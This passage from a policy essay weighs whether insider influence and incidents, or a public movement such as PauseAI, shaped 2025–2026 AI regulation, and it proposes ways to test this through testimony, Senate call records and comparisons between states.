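The events of 2026 considerably support the view that insiders and incidents were enough to move AI policy. Marches for AI safety had drawn about a thousand people at most, yet the heads of the leading companies were asking for ways to slow down, and the government had kept two of the most powerful models off the market for more than two weeks. In June, officials acted within days of learning about a possible security problem and showed no sign of waiting for voters, as Da Rui and Fournes say politicians do even when they accept the experts' case.

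But the results were mostly weak or temporary. The accord is voluntary, and the testing programme is officially voluntary too. Both state laws are binding, but both governors settled for rules that the industry could accept. None of these decisions permanently stops a company from building a more dangerous model. If a constituency's role is to make officials impose burdens that companies would rather avoid, the lack of one could plausibly explain this pattern.

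Relying on incidents to prompt policy is also risky. After a hack, a company can repair its systems and officials can respond before something worse happens. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there might be no second chance with a superintelligence. Politicians who act only after visible failures could handle computer security fairly well and still be too late to prevent a disaster caused by superintelligence.

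Another argument for a movement is that public anger gave insiders their chance to influence policy. Good evidence supports this for 2025, when opposition to the federal ban on state AI laws protected the states' freedom to legislate. The evidence for 2026 is much weaker. Officials cited hackers and China to explain their decisions, and they rejected the populists' demand for mandatory testing. They might have worried privately about voters, as Reagan's advisers did about the nuclear freeze, but nobody has yet produced comparable testimony.

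Testimony from the people involved would help more than another poll. Sacks and the officials who revised the June order could say whether anyone discussed voters before Trump signed it. Hochul's staff could explain why she weakened one AI measure and strengthened her position on another. Their accounts would be more convincing if they matched messages written at the time.

Senators' offices also keep records of calls. Researchers could check whether senators who received more calls about the federal ban came out against it sooner than similar colleagues. They would have to use positions senators took before the final vote, since 99 senators voted the same way.

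Comparing states could show whether organised pressure produces stronger laws, but California and New York alone are a poor test because New York copied most of its law from California's. A better study would include states where similar bills failed and would measure industry lobbying and public campaigning before each vote. It could also check whether legislators weakened their bills after Leading the Future began spending against sponsors like Bores.

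Congress may provide a more direct test of PauseAI's theory. If it passes a law letting the government block dangerous training before any large public campaign demands one, especially over the objections of other companies, the theory will look much weaker. It will be harder to argue that persuading insiders was enough if company leaders keep asking for binding rules and Congress keeps accepting voluntary promises.
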